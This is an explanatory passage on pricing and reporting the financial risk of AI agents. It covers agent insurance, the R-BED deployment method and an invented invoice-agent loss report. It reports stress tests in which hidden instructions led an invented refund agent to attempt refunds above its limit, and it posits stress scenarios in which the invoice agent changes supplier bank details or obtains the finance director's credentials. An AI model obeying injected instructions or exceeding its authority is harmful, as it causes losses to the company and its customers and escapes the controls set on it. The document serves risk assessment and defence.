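*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for handling money while an agent works. A third party holds the agent's fee and releases it only after someone checks the result. Some jobs also require the customer to hand over money before anyone can check the work. An insurer can cover that money for a premium. It may also require the agent's provider to deposit collateral, which the provider can lose if the agent fails.

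In one example, a customer wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium $0.20 and the collateral $1. If the customer declines the cover or the provider refuses to post collateral, the exchange goes ahead only if a person accepts the full risk.

In a simulation of such a market, the insurer cannot observe the true probability of failure, p. It uses an estimate,

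p̂ = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false alarm rate,

and charges

premium = p̂ × (1 − k) × M × (1 + loading),

where M is the money at risk, k is the share covered by collateral and the loading pays for the insurer's costs and profit. The share k rises with p̂, from almost nothing for jobs that look safe to almost everything for jobs that look dangerous.

Suppose the insurer covers one of the invoice agent's $5,000 payments, which has a 0.001 chance of being harmful. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%, p̂ is about 0.021, or 21 times the true probability. If k is 5% and the loading is 20%, the premium is about $119, although the expected loss before any recovery is only $5. A premium can therefore be high because the insurer cannot reliably tell harmful payments from harmless ones, even if the agent is not dangerous.

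Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs and concluded that insurance can substantially reduce customers' losses, but that it can strain the insurer's finances and that collateral creates friction for providers. They did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates. Their loss model covers only monetary assets, so it does not solve the problem of unlike harms that Nagaraj and Lee identified.

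### Keeping the figures apart

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) offers a middle position in its method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The method expresses financial losses in money but does not convert other harms into money to add them up, and it produces no overall score.

R-BED also separates expected loss from stressed loss and tail loss. A company can estimate stressed loss, the loss in a stated severe scenario, without assigning that scenario a probability. It should report tail loss, such as VaR, only if it has a defensible distribution of losses. Even when expected loss is low, the company should still examine the severe scenarios. Insurance does not count as reducing harm, because it only changes who pays.

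Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent. Hidden instructions led it to attempt refunds above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. None of 25 forced attempts resulted in a refund, but with so few attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the company's preset maximum of 10%. After the company added a separate check on the server, none of 60 forced attempts succeeded, which lowered the upper bound to 6.0%.

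Even then, the company could run only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests. It had an absolute ban on unauthorised refunds and no evidence from real operation that the ban would hold.

Nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether trained reviewers would agree when they apply it to the same system.

### A report on the invoice agent

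An R-BED report would begin with five measures of exposure. The figures below describe an invented year of 250 working days without an attack.

| Quantity | What it covers | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total business exposure | Everything the activity puts at risk, with or without AI | $60 million in supplier payments |
| AI-influenced exposure | The part that the agent's output influenced | $22.5 million |
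| Affected decisions | Decisions in which something failed, whether or not harm followed | 25 payments |
| Harmed decisions | Failures that caused harm | 10 payments |
| Incremental loss | The extra loss compared with not using the agent | $8,000 |

The ten harmful payments cost $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total, and staff doing the same work would have lost $12,000 through mistakes. The first figure in the table is 7,500 times the last, so a company that reported only one of them could make the agent look either very dangerous or nearly harmless. The second figure covers only the agent's own payments. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, that figure should also include the staff's payments to that supplier.

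The rest of the report would cover possible losses and the harms without an agreed price:

| Entry | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Expected loss on its own payments | $78 on an ordinary day, or $1,470 averaged over all days if attacks come on one day in 100 |
| Stressed loss: three days of theft with changed bank details | $1.05 million |
| Stressed loss: the agent obtains the finance director's credentials | $8 million, or $400,000 if the company keeps the money for bills in a separate account |
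| Tail loss | No figure, because the company has only guessed the probabilities |
| Leaked records | Up to 10,000 a day, with no way to recall them; none of 60 staged attempts succeeded, so the upper bound is 6.0% per attempt |
| Deleted invoices | Up to 50 a day, which staff can restore for 30 days |
| Payments to suppliers under sanctions | Prohibited, but no evidence yet that the controls work |
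| Insurance | Pays up to $90,000 per loss and does not reduce any other entry |

Because the company has no evidence on the prohibited payments, R-BED would not allow full deployment. A restricted trial might be possible if a separate, already tested system blocked payments to any supplier on a sanctions list.

Separate figures make agents harder to compare. Suppose a second agent cannot change bank details but makes more ordinary mistakes. Its expected loss on an ordinary day is $120, compared with $78 for the current agent, but its stressed loss over three days is $600,000, compared with $1.05 million. The two measures therefore rank the agents in opposite orders.

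The directors can still choose between them without a universal score. The rival costs an extra $42 a day, or $10,500 a year, and would save $450,000 in the severe scenario. If the directors consider only average losses, the rival is the better choice when the chance of that scenario is more than about 2.3% a year. Directors who doubt that the company could survive a loss of $1.05 million might choose it at a much lower probability.
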